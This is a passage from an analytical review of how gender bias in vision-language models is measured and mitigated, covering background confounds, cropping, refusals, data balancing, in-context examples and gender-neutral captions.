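Even these modest correlations are hard to interpret, because the features that predict gender poorly were also altered the least. A small shift in hue or brightness leaves every object recognisable, while a blur or a black patch removes information. Altering objects and backgrounds might therefore have changed the scores more than altering hue or brightness, even if objects and backgrounds had no connection with gender. A fairer comparison would use alterations that change the model's internal representation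 of the photograph by the same amount.

### What a change of 175% amounts to

The 175% change comes from mPLUG-Owl3 on COCO-gender, where a weak blur moved YGap from −0.9 to −2.5 percentage points. LLaVA-OneVision's YGap went from −1.1 to −3.0 points, a change of 166%. These percentages are large mainly because the original gaps were small. No alteration of any strength moved a model's YGap by more than about 2.1 points.

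Dividing by the original gap also hides the direction of the change. A gap that moves from 0.010 to −0.007 has a Δ of 170%, although it has shrunk and now favors the other gender. A gap that grows from 0.010 to 0.027 has the same Δ. Hirota and colleagues left out five combinations whose original gap was below half a percentage point, because Δ would have been unstable. In the remaining 19, no alteration changed which gender received more "Yes" answers.

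Blurring the background shifted YGap by one or two points. This is probably a real effect rather than random variation, since changing the brightness moved YGap by at most about 0.2 points. For some small gaps, the shift caused by the setting was comparable in size to the gap itself.

The gaps are small partly because YGap averages the signed differences between men and women over all the questions, so opposite differences cancel out. A model that answers "Yes" more often for men when asked about carpenters, and more often for women by the same amount when asked about nurses, scores zero. InternVL-2.5 had a YGap of 0.00 points on FACET, but it could still have treated men and women differently on individual questions. Girrbach, Huang and colleagues tested every question separately and found significant gender differences for more than 80% of occupations in three models from the preceding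 InternVL2 series.

The dual-encoder results don't depend on such small denominators. Under a weak blur, average MaxSkew rose most for a version of CLIP on PHASE, from 0.180 to 0.250. For a typical prompt, the more common gender went from about 599 to 642 of the top 1,000 results. That is a substantial change, although 1,000 results is a lot for these collections. The balanced version of COCO-gender has at most 3,136 photographs, so about a third of them count as "top" results for every prompt, including many that hardly match it.

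The models also differed so little that modest changes could reorder the rankings. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased when the researchers blacked out more objects (the ranking leaves out InternVL-2.5, whose gap was near zero). Its original YGap was 0.65 points, just below two other models' gaps of 0.68 and 0.72. With 20% of objects blacked out, Qwen2-VL's gap was 1.20 points. The study's main results give this change as 2.5%, but the gaps in its appendix imply about 85%.

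Blurring had less effect on the ranking of the dual-encoder models on COCO-gender. A weak blur left the order the same, and a stronger one only swapped models next to each other in the ranking. SigLIP was the most biased throughout. Smith and colleagues found that the MaxSkew scores of five CLIP-type models ranged from 0.22 to 0.28 on ordinary balanced photographs, but only from 0.22 to 0.24 on edited pairs with matching backgrounds. Much of the apparent difference between those models seems to have depended on the backgrounds.

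### Why the scores changed

Weakly blurring the backgrounds raised MaxSkew for the dual-encoder models in all 20 combinations of model and collection. Among the generative models, the size of the gap grew in 11 of 19 combinations and shrank in 8. If differences between men's and women's backgrounds were creating the measured bias, blurring those backgrounds should have reduced it.

A plausible explanation is that blurring the background makes the person stand out, so the model responds more strongly to the person's gender. In that case, the original backgrounds were partly hiding a bias, which is a different distortion from the one in the invented sports field example. The blur itself could also matter because it makes an ordinary snapshot look more like a professional portrait.

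Hirota and colleagues argue mathematically that if a feature is equally common among men and women, altering it should leave the gap about the same. Their derivation assumes that the altered features have the same distribution as the originals, which isn't true when every background is blurred. If blurring strengthens the model's response to gender, the gap will grow even in a collection where men and women appear against identical backgrounds. A large Δ therefore doesn't prove that the original gap was confounded.

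Blacking out objects had a more consistent effect in the expected direction. Hiding 10% of them lowered MaxSkew in all 20 dual-encoder combinations and shrank the gap in 13 of 19 generative ones. This fits the idea that objects contribute to the measured bias. But a black patch over a stethoscope also removes good evidence that an image matches the prompt "A photo of a doctor". MaxSkew could then fall because a search with less evidence tends to return a more random mixture of people. Some patches may also cover evidence about the person, because the detector lists clothes as objects and, as the researchers note, the patches occasionally hid parts of a face.

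None of these results shows that a model inferred gender from the setting. A kitchen can make a model say that someone would be suited to work as a cook without affecting its judgement of the person's gender. Or the kitchen could lead the model to treat the person as a woman and answer from a stereotype about women. Only the second is a context shortcut, but blurring the kitchen could change the answer in either case.

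The second route is probably uncommon in these benchmarks, because the person's gender is usually easy to see. Girrbach, Huang and colleagues asked 22 VLMs for the gender of people in about 205,000 photographs, including those in MIAP and PHASE, and every model agreed with the labels more than 94% of the time. Hirota and colleagues checked that human viewers still recognised gender after the alterations. Asking the models for the person's gender before and after the blur would have tested for the shortcut directly.

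### Cropping to the person

Girrbach, Huang and colleagues tried to remove the confound before measuring bias. In their example, a model associates wearing a suit with having more skills. If more men than women wear suits in the images, its clothing bias will look like gender bias.

The researchers took 5,000 pictures of adults, balanced by gender, from collections that included MIAP, PHASE and FairFace, a set of face photographs. They cropped the MIAP and PHASE photographs to the box around each person, and dropped PHASE pictures of people doing activities such as sports or playing music. They then asked a large VLM, InternVL2-40B, whether each picture showed a recognisable job, and removed those where the probability of "yes" was above 25%. *See, Don't Assume* (2025), from the researchers' institute, MCML, gives uniforms and tools as examples of the clues they wanted to avoid.

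This filter agreed with another model, GPT-4V, on about 90% of nearly 6,000 pictures. It also found more job clues in pictures of men than of women in MIAP, PHASE and the version of FairFace with wider margins. If the filter applied the same standard to men and women, this is direct evidence of the confound. But the smaller InternVL2 models showed some of the strongest links between gender and occupation in the same study, so the filter may have been more likely to report job clues when the picture showed a man.

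Gender gaps remained after the cropping and filtering. For each question, the researchers compared the average probability of "Yes" for men and women and counted a difference as bias if it was significant at p < 0.001. Every model showed a bias on more than 65% of the personality traits. The models tended to associate negative traits such as "moody" and "arrogant" with men. The only skills they strongly associated with men were "lead" and "work under pressure". They also linked construction work and carpentry to men, and nursing and secretarial work to women.

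The number of significant questions is a poor measure of how large the gaps are. If the test pools all 5,000 pictures, a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations is enough to be statistically significant. Still, any setting removed by the crop cannot explain these differences, so they are better evidence that a model is responding to the person than gaps measured on whole photographs.

Clothes and held objects that remain after cropping can still confound the measurement. Even tightly framed faces vary in ways that affect a model's judgement. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 artificial faces in which age, gender, race, smiling, lighting and pose varied independently. They measured how closely CLIP matched each face with descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person". Smiling changed these scores more than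 age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did.

If the women in an image collection smile more than the men, a model could rate them as friendlier because of the smiles. This difference in smiling might cause some of the association between men and "moody", though Hausladen and colleagues tested CLIP, not the models that Girrbach, Huang and colleagues used.

Cropping also makes the test less like ordinary use. Hirota and colleagues kept the full photographs because people rarely give a model a picture of an isolated person, and Smith and colleagues make a similar objection to tests based on cropped faces. Cropping is a more serious problem for studying context shortcuts, because a test that crops out a kitchen cannot show whether the kitchen affects the model. Full photographs keep the setting's effect but mix it with the effects of everything else that differs between the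 men and women pictured.

Chen and colleagues avoided this choice by editing only the face. They still found gender gaps, so confounding by the setting cannot explain all of the bias in current models. Their edits expressed the intended race and gender in 97.9% of cases, but they had to discard 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because the models refused to answer.

### When models decline to answer

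Refusals have become a bigger obstacle since Girrbach, Huang and colleagues ran their tests. The models they tested chose "Unsure" for an average of 9% to 31% of prompts, depending on the model series. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) asked newer models a sample of the same kind of question. They counted 71% of responses from InternVL3.5-38B as refusals, 97% from GPT-5 and 98% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They count any output that cannot be used to compare groups as a refusal, so these figures may include "Unsure" answers.

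If a model almost never answers "Yes", its YGap will be close to zero whatever associations it has learned, and a tiny change in its answers can produce a very large Δ. Asking the model to describe the photograph usually avoids refusals, but Hirota, Boone and colleagues point out that descriptions depend heavily on surroundings that differ between men and women.

One method is to present the photograph as a picture of the user and ask for something unrelated. After the words "I've attached my photo", the model has to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer an exam question. None of the models refused. In the stories, mechanics were more common for male users and nurses were more common for female users. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gender difference in the stories was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B, although chance differences between the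 two sets of stories also raise this score.

The photographs show mostly faces, and the task has nothing to do with the background, so the setting is much less likely to distort the result. For the same reason, this method can't detect a context shortcut. It measures how a user's apparent gender affects a story, though smiles or lighting could still differ between the groups.

### Reporting bias together with sensitivity

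Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of confounding features. Many features of a photograph have no labels, so researchers cannot balance them, and generated images have their own biases. Removing everything that correlates with gender could also remove information that is legitimately useful to a model. They therefore propose publishing each bias score alongside its average Δ, so readers can see how much the score depends on other features.

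They compare a model with a YGap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% to one with a YGap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%, and call the first "more reliably unbiased". But a 10% change puts the first gap between 0.045 and 0.055, while a 50% change puts the second between 0.015 and 0.045. The second model's score is less stable in relative terms, but its gap is still smaller under changes of that size.

The researchers also suggest a combined score,

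β = bias × (1 + αΔ),

where α sets how heavily instability counts. If Δ is a fraction instead of a percentage, multiplying it by the original bias cancels the denominator, which leaves

β = |M| + α |M − M′|.

The combined score is therefore the original gap plus α times the absolute change, and a small original gap doesn't inflate it. In the example, the first model scores better only if α is greater than 2, so the ranking depends on the choice of α.

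Publishing M and M′ themselves, with their signs and margins of error, would avoid that choice. Readers could then see whether a gap grew, shrank or reversed after blurring, which neither Δ nor β can show. Separate results for each question would also reveal opposite biases about carpenters and nurses that cancel out in the average.

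## Changes to data, prompts and wording that try to remove the shortcut

Trying to fix a model's errors also tests what causes them. If balancing the number of men and women shown in kitchens in the training data stops a model from calling male cooks women, the imbalance probably caused the error. If changing the prompt is enough, the model could already recognize the cook as a man but still used the wrong word.

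### Balancing the training photographs

The simplest fix is to train on equal numbers of photographs of men and women. Burns and colleagues tried this with their captioning model, and it barely changed the results. The invented dataset below shows why. It starts with twice as many photographs of men as of women, and the fix uses each photograph of a woman twice.

| Setting | Men | Women before | Women after | Share of women before | Share of women after |
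|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 67% |
| Skateboard | 300 | 15 | 30 | 5% | 9% |
| Anywhere else | 600 | 385 | 770 | 39% | 56% |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 50% |

The totals are now equal, but there are still ten men with a skateboard for every woman with one. The link between kitchens and women is as strong as before, because a kitchen doubles the odds of "woman" in both versions. In one respect the repair has made things worse, because "woman" is now the better guess for a model that sees only the kitchen. Before the repair, "man" and "woman" were equally likely in a kitchen.

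A stricter fix balances men and women within each setting, which here means using each of the 15 photographs of women with skateboards 20 times. A model can easily memorize 15 photographs that it sees that often. This fix also corrects only for things that somebody has labeled. Suppose a child appears with 50 of the 100 women in kitchens but only 10 of the 100 men. If nobody labeled the children, the kitchens look balanced, but an adult pictured with a child in a kitchen is still five times as likely to be a woman as a man.

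*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* tested this stricter balancing on COCO and imSitu in 2019. The researchers trained one classifier to infer a person's gender from only the objects or activities that a model had predicted, and another to infer it from the correct labels. The classifier that used the predictions was more accurate. Its advantage was about the same after the researchers made every label equally common with men and women.

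That test measures the link from gender to objects, not the context shortcut, but unlabeled features are a problem in both directions.

*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) avoids the need for labels by using an image model to repaint the person in a photograph, so the same kitchen can appear once with a man and once with a woman. Everything outside the repainted area then appears equally often with men and women, whether or not anyone has labeled it. The study reports less bias in image classification and captioning without a loss of performance.

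Editing photographs tests the cause better than repeating them, because editing removes the pairing of setting and gender from the data. But exaggerated gender cues in the repainted people could also explain an improvement, so the study filters its edited pictures to limit such problems. A VLM already trained on hundreds of millions of web images would start with the old pairings, and a small edited collection might not undo them.

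### Correcting captions and suppressing features

In *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) trained a second model to correct a captioner's output without changing the captioner itself. They made biased versions of human captions, for instance with the wrong gender or more stereotyped words. Given the photograph and the biased caption, the second model learned to recover the original human caption.

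They designed it to address both directions of the association. Earlier methods that made captioning models focus on the person reduced gender errors, but the captions contained more words stereotypical of the person's gender. For example, a model that focuses more on the person may be more reliable at writing "woman" but also more likely to mention a dress.

If a corrector reliably changes "woman" to "man" in captions of male cooks, the photographs must have contained usable evidence of gender that the first model didn't use or gave too little weight. This doesn't show that the kitchen caused the error. The corrector also learns from human captions, so if annotators wrote "man" for a motorcyclist whose gender wasn't visible, it learns to change captions to match that guess.

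Other methods act inside a trained model. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, for example, suppresses features that carry demographic information. According to Xiang and colleagues, steering a model's internal features or recalibrating its output probabilities gives inconsistent results across tasks.

A gender feature may get its signal from a face, a dress or a kitchen, so suppressing the feature weakens the signal from all of them. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from a model's picture vectors, its guesses about covered nurses moved towards "male" rather than towards an even split. To target the context shortcut, a method would have to remove only the part of the signal that remains when the person is covered.

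### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can include a few solved examples, such as photographs with captions, before the photograph the model has to describe. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had.

Xiang and colleagues tested how the gender of the people in the examples affects six open VLMs. The table gives each model's results without examples. The gap is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women. The last four columns show results from a test in which the models chose between "his" and "her" for VisoGender photographs.

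| Model | COCO captions: wrong | Gap | Worker alone: wrong | Gap | Worker with another person: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.56% | −0.9 | 1.4% | −2.9 | 15.6% | −8.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.52% | −0.1 | 13.8% | −27.5 | 23.8% | −45.4 |
| Idefics3 | 0.94% | −1.7 | 0.7% | −1.4 | 16.0% | −8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.05% | −0.1 | 6.5% | +13.0 | 23.8% | +35.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.19% | 0.0 | 5.1% | −4.3 | 17.6% | −3.4 |
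| Qwen3-VL | 0.19% | +0.2 | 1.4% | +2.9 | 16.4% | +3.6 |

A model can have a small gap and still make many errors. When a second person is present, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL have gaps of under 4 points, but each chooses the wrong pronoun about one time in six. If half of those photographs show a man and a woman together, and all the errors were on that half, the models were wrong on 31% to 48% of the mixed pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Like CLIP on the same collection, they seem to have trouble identifying which person the pronoun should refer to.

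Xiang and colleagues then added as many as eight examples showing only men, only women, or equal numbers of each. They repeated each condition with five sets of examples and averaged the results. The next table gives the error rates for men and for women, in that order, on the photographs with a second person.

| Model | No examples | Eight men | Eight women | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
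| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1% / 46% | 5% / 42% | 54% / 2% | 22% / 19% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 42% / 6% | 9% / 40% | 67% / 1% | 31% / 16% |
| Qwen3-VL | 18% / 15% | 1% / 65% | 44% / 2% | 13% / 23% |

Examples of one gender usually push a model's answers towards that gender. Qwen3-VL's answers were nearly balanced without examples, but after eight examples with "his" it chose "his" for 65% of the women. The one exception among the six models was MiniCPM, whose large gap shrank slightly with male examples.

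Balanced examples reduced MiniCPM's gap from 45 points to 3, but lowered its overall error rate only from 24% to 20%. The examples mostly moved errors from women to men, as happens when a model's preference for one word changes but its ability to tell the cases apart does not. The gap also depended heavily on which examples the model saw, with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

The same repair did work for MiniCPM when the worker was alone. Four examples of each gender cut its error rate for women from 27.5% to 3.2%, while the rate for men rose only from zero to 1.4%. Even eight examples that were all male lowered the error rate for women to 8.7%, so the model could evidently already recognise these women.

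One likely explanation is that the prompt without examples contains only a photograph and the start of a sentence, with no instruction. A model can complete "The doctor and" using patterns learned from text and largely ignore the photograph. The examples show that the pronoun should match the person in the photograph. If so, the prompt's wording, rather than the picture, caused most of MiniCPM's errors on women working alone.

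Phi-3.5-vision doesn't fit this account as well. Balanced examples raised its error rate for men working alone from 13% to 18%. Every balanced set ended with a woman, so a tendency to repeat the latest pronoun may have contributed to the increase.

The effect on captions was smaller but usually in the same direction. It was largest for Phi-3.5-vision on DCI, a collection with longer human captions, where the model used the wrong gender for 7.4% of women after eight male examples and 10.6% of men after eight female ones. Qwen3-VL's captions hardly changed. The gender of the examples also made little difference when three of the models answered questions such as whether a person was sitting or standing, as the gap between men and women in those answers differed by at most 1.8 points between conditions. This suggests that the examples affect which gendered word a model chooses more than its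 general understanding of men and women.

Programs often pick the examples that most resemble the new photograph. Xiang and colleagues tested this with a COCO pool of 538 men and 267 women. When the program picked captions that matched the photograph, Phi-3.5-vision's gap was −2.35 points, slightly worse than the −1.88 with male examples only. The gap shrank to −1.31 when the pool had equal numbers of men and women, and to −0.75 when the examples were chosen at random with four of each gender.

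An equal pool of women and men wasn't enough, possibly because the examples were chosen by similarity. A search for photographs similar to one of a skateboarder returns other skateboarders, and going by the skateboards in the count table, most of them are men even if half the pool is women. The chosen examples could therefore bring the pairing of setting and gender back into the prompt.

### Examples that contradict the usual pattern

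*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the context shortcut, although none of its tasks involves gender. A model shown a peacock with three legs and asked to count them may answer "2" because peacocks normally have two. The researchers wanted to know whether such a model can't count the legs, or can count them but gives the usual number anyway.

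They treat the answer as a mixture of different ways of solving the task:

p(A | I, Q, D) = Σ p(A | I, Q, s) p(s | I, Q, D),

where A is the answer, I the image, Q the question, D the examples and s a way of answering. One way is to recognise the animal and recall its usual number of legs, and another is to count. Both work for an ordinary peacock. Examples can help by making the second way more likely, as long as the model is able to count.

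The five tasks covered leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. Some pictures followed the usual pattern and others broke it. Wang and colleagues balanced the answers in the examples and, where possible, mixed typical and untypical pictures.

Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, by 27.2 percentage points on untypical pictures and by 2.9 on typical ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on untypical pictures and lost 1.6 on typical ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have improved by similar amounts on both kinds of picture.

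Another possible explanation is that the model learned to give unusual answers without using the picture, since about half of the examples were unusual. The counting results show some sign of this, as the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on untypical animals but lost 7 on typical ones. On most of the other tasks, accuracy on typical pictures hardly fell, which is better evidence that the model was using the picture.

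The improvement depended on model size. The eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which Xiang and colleagues also used, gained only 5 to 9 points on untypical pictures in three tasks and got worse in the other two. Its accuracy on unusual directions fell by 11.5 points.

The two studies are fairly consistent. Examples fixed most of MiniCPM's errors on lone workers, where it could already recognise the person, but helped little with pairs of people, where all six models struggled. However, Xiang and colleagues balanced only the gender of the people in their examples. An experiment closer to Wang and colleagues' design would include examples of men in kitchens and women in workshops alongside the usual pairings, then test the model on new people in both settings. If errors fell only for the untypical pairings, the setting would be their likely cause, and the model would have been able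 to ignore it.

### Synthetic pictures in the examples

Xiang and colleagues also tried replacing the photographs in the examples with generated pictures. They gave the COCO captions to two image generators, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and left the captions in the prompt unchanged.

The clearest benefit was for Phi-3.5-vision with eight female examples. Among captions that named a gender, the gap between men and women fell from 2.5 points to 1.6 with FLUX and 1.9 with Stable Diffusion. Most other changes were a few tenths of a point or less, and some were for the worse. The captions were identical, so the pictures must have contributed to the examples' effect.

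Xiang and colleagues present this as a way to reduce bias without harming the captions, and CLIPScore stayed stable. But with eight male examples, MiniCPM's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 37.0 to 31.3 when FLUX pictures replaced the photographs. Its captions also grew from 11.7 words to 14.5.

Four real photographs had almost the same effect as those eight synthetic ones, with a score of 31.9 and captions averaging 14.2 words, compared with 25 words without any examples. MiniCPM may have imitated the synthetic examples less, in which case both their style and their bias would have less effect on its captions. That would be useful if the examples are biased, but it wouldn't remove a shortcut the model learned in training.

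### Writing "person" instead

Neutral captions account for some of the low error rates on COCO. Every COCO example in Xiang and colleagues' prompts contained a gendered word, so their results show the effect of discouraging neutral captions. The table compares captions written without examples with captions written after four examples of each gender.

| Model | Names a gender: no examples | Names a gender: eight examples | Wrong: no examples | Wrong: eight examples |
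|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 91.5% | 88.8% | 0.52% | 0.46% |
| Idefics3 | 73.3% | 78.2% | 0.94% | 0.87% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.1% | 79.1% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| InternVL3.5 | 54.7% | 90.7% | 0.19% | 0.99% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 21.0% | 90.1% | 0.05% | 1.26% |

The error rate rose only for the two models that began naming gender much more often. For Phi-3.5-vision, the share of wrong words among gendered captions also rose, from about 0.2% to 1.4%. The model may have been using "person" for the people who were hardest to classify, which is sensible, but two randomly chosen examples were enough to raise its share of gendered captions from 21% to 83%.

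The wording of a question can have the same effect in commercial systems. In *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025) asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot and Grok to describe 50 fashion photographs in Spanish, half from the men's section of a fashion collection and half from the women's. Each system described every photograph twice, producing 300 captions in total.

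The researchers asked GPT-4o and Grok to describe "the person" in the picture. Copilot answered that request in consistently neutral terms, so they asked it to describe "the man or woman" instead, and it then named a gender for half of the photographs. The change in wording makes the comparison between systems unfair, but it shows that Copilot could assign a gender despite its earlier neutral captions.

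| System | Matches the collection's label | Contradicts it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Copilot | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Grok | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Each row combines a photograph's two captions, with a gendered caption taking priority over a neutral one, so individual captions were probably neutral more often than the table shows.

GPT-4o and Grok used neutral descriptions more often for people whose clothes or hair contradicted the stereotype of their labeled gender. Each system avoided naming a gender for three of the four people in this group, and for only two of the 43 whose appearance matched the stereotype. Four photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern suggests a problem with selective neutrality, where a system calls a conventionally dressed woman "a woman" but calls a man in clothes associated with women "a person".

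The study varied clothes, hair and shoes but not the setting, so this is caution about appearance. The same thing could happen with settings. If a model writes "woman" for a female cook and "person" for an equally visible male cook, neither word is usually counted as an error, but the kitchen has still affected the model's choice of word.

Some companies remove gendered words from their labels. In February 2020, Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service, which labels photographs, would use "person" in place of "man" and "woman". It explained that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance, and that such labels could create or reinforce unfair bias. This change prevents explicit gender errors, whatever their cause. But the underlying network may still associate kitchens with women, just as the models that described covered workers in neutral terms may still have had a male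 default.

The same rule is harder to apply to a model that writes sentences. Xiang and colleagues' list of gendered words includes pronouns and terms such as "bride", "groom", "waitress" and "policeman", and removing all of them can make a description vague or clumsy.

### Whether a description should name gender

The main argument for naming gender is that people who can't see a photograph want to know what sighted people see in it. If a picture shows a man and a woman arguing, "the man" and "the woman" are shorter and easier to follow than "the first person" and "the second person". A ban on all gendered words also withholds information in the many cases where a model would have gotten the gender right.

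However, a photograph doesn't show how people identify, and a description that misgenders someone can hurt them. Low average error rates do little to ease this concern, because they provide little information about errors for non-binary people or anyone whose appearance or surroundings are unusual.

*"It's Complicated"* (Bennett et al., 2021) reports interviews with screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Participants wanted to know what people in images looked like, but were also concerned that descriptions might misrepresent others or themselves.

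When the gender of the people in a picture is already known, for instance because they described themselves, a caption can use their own words and the model doesn't have to infer it. For strangers, the caption can mention a beard, long hair or a dress and leave any conclusion about gender to the reader. This avoids a forced choice between "man" and "woman", but the model may still infer details from the setting, such as describing an apron that isn't there because the picture shows a kitchen.
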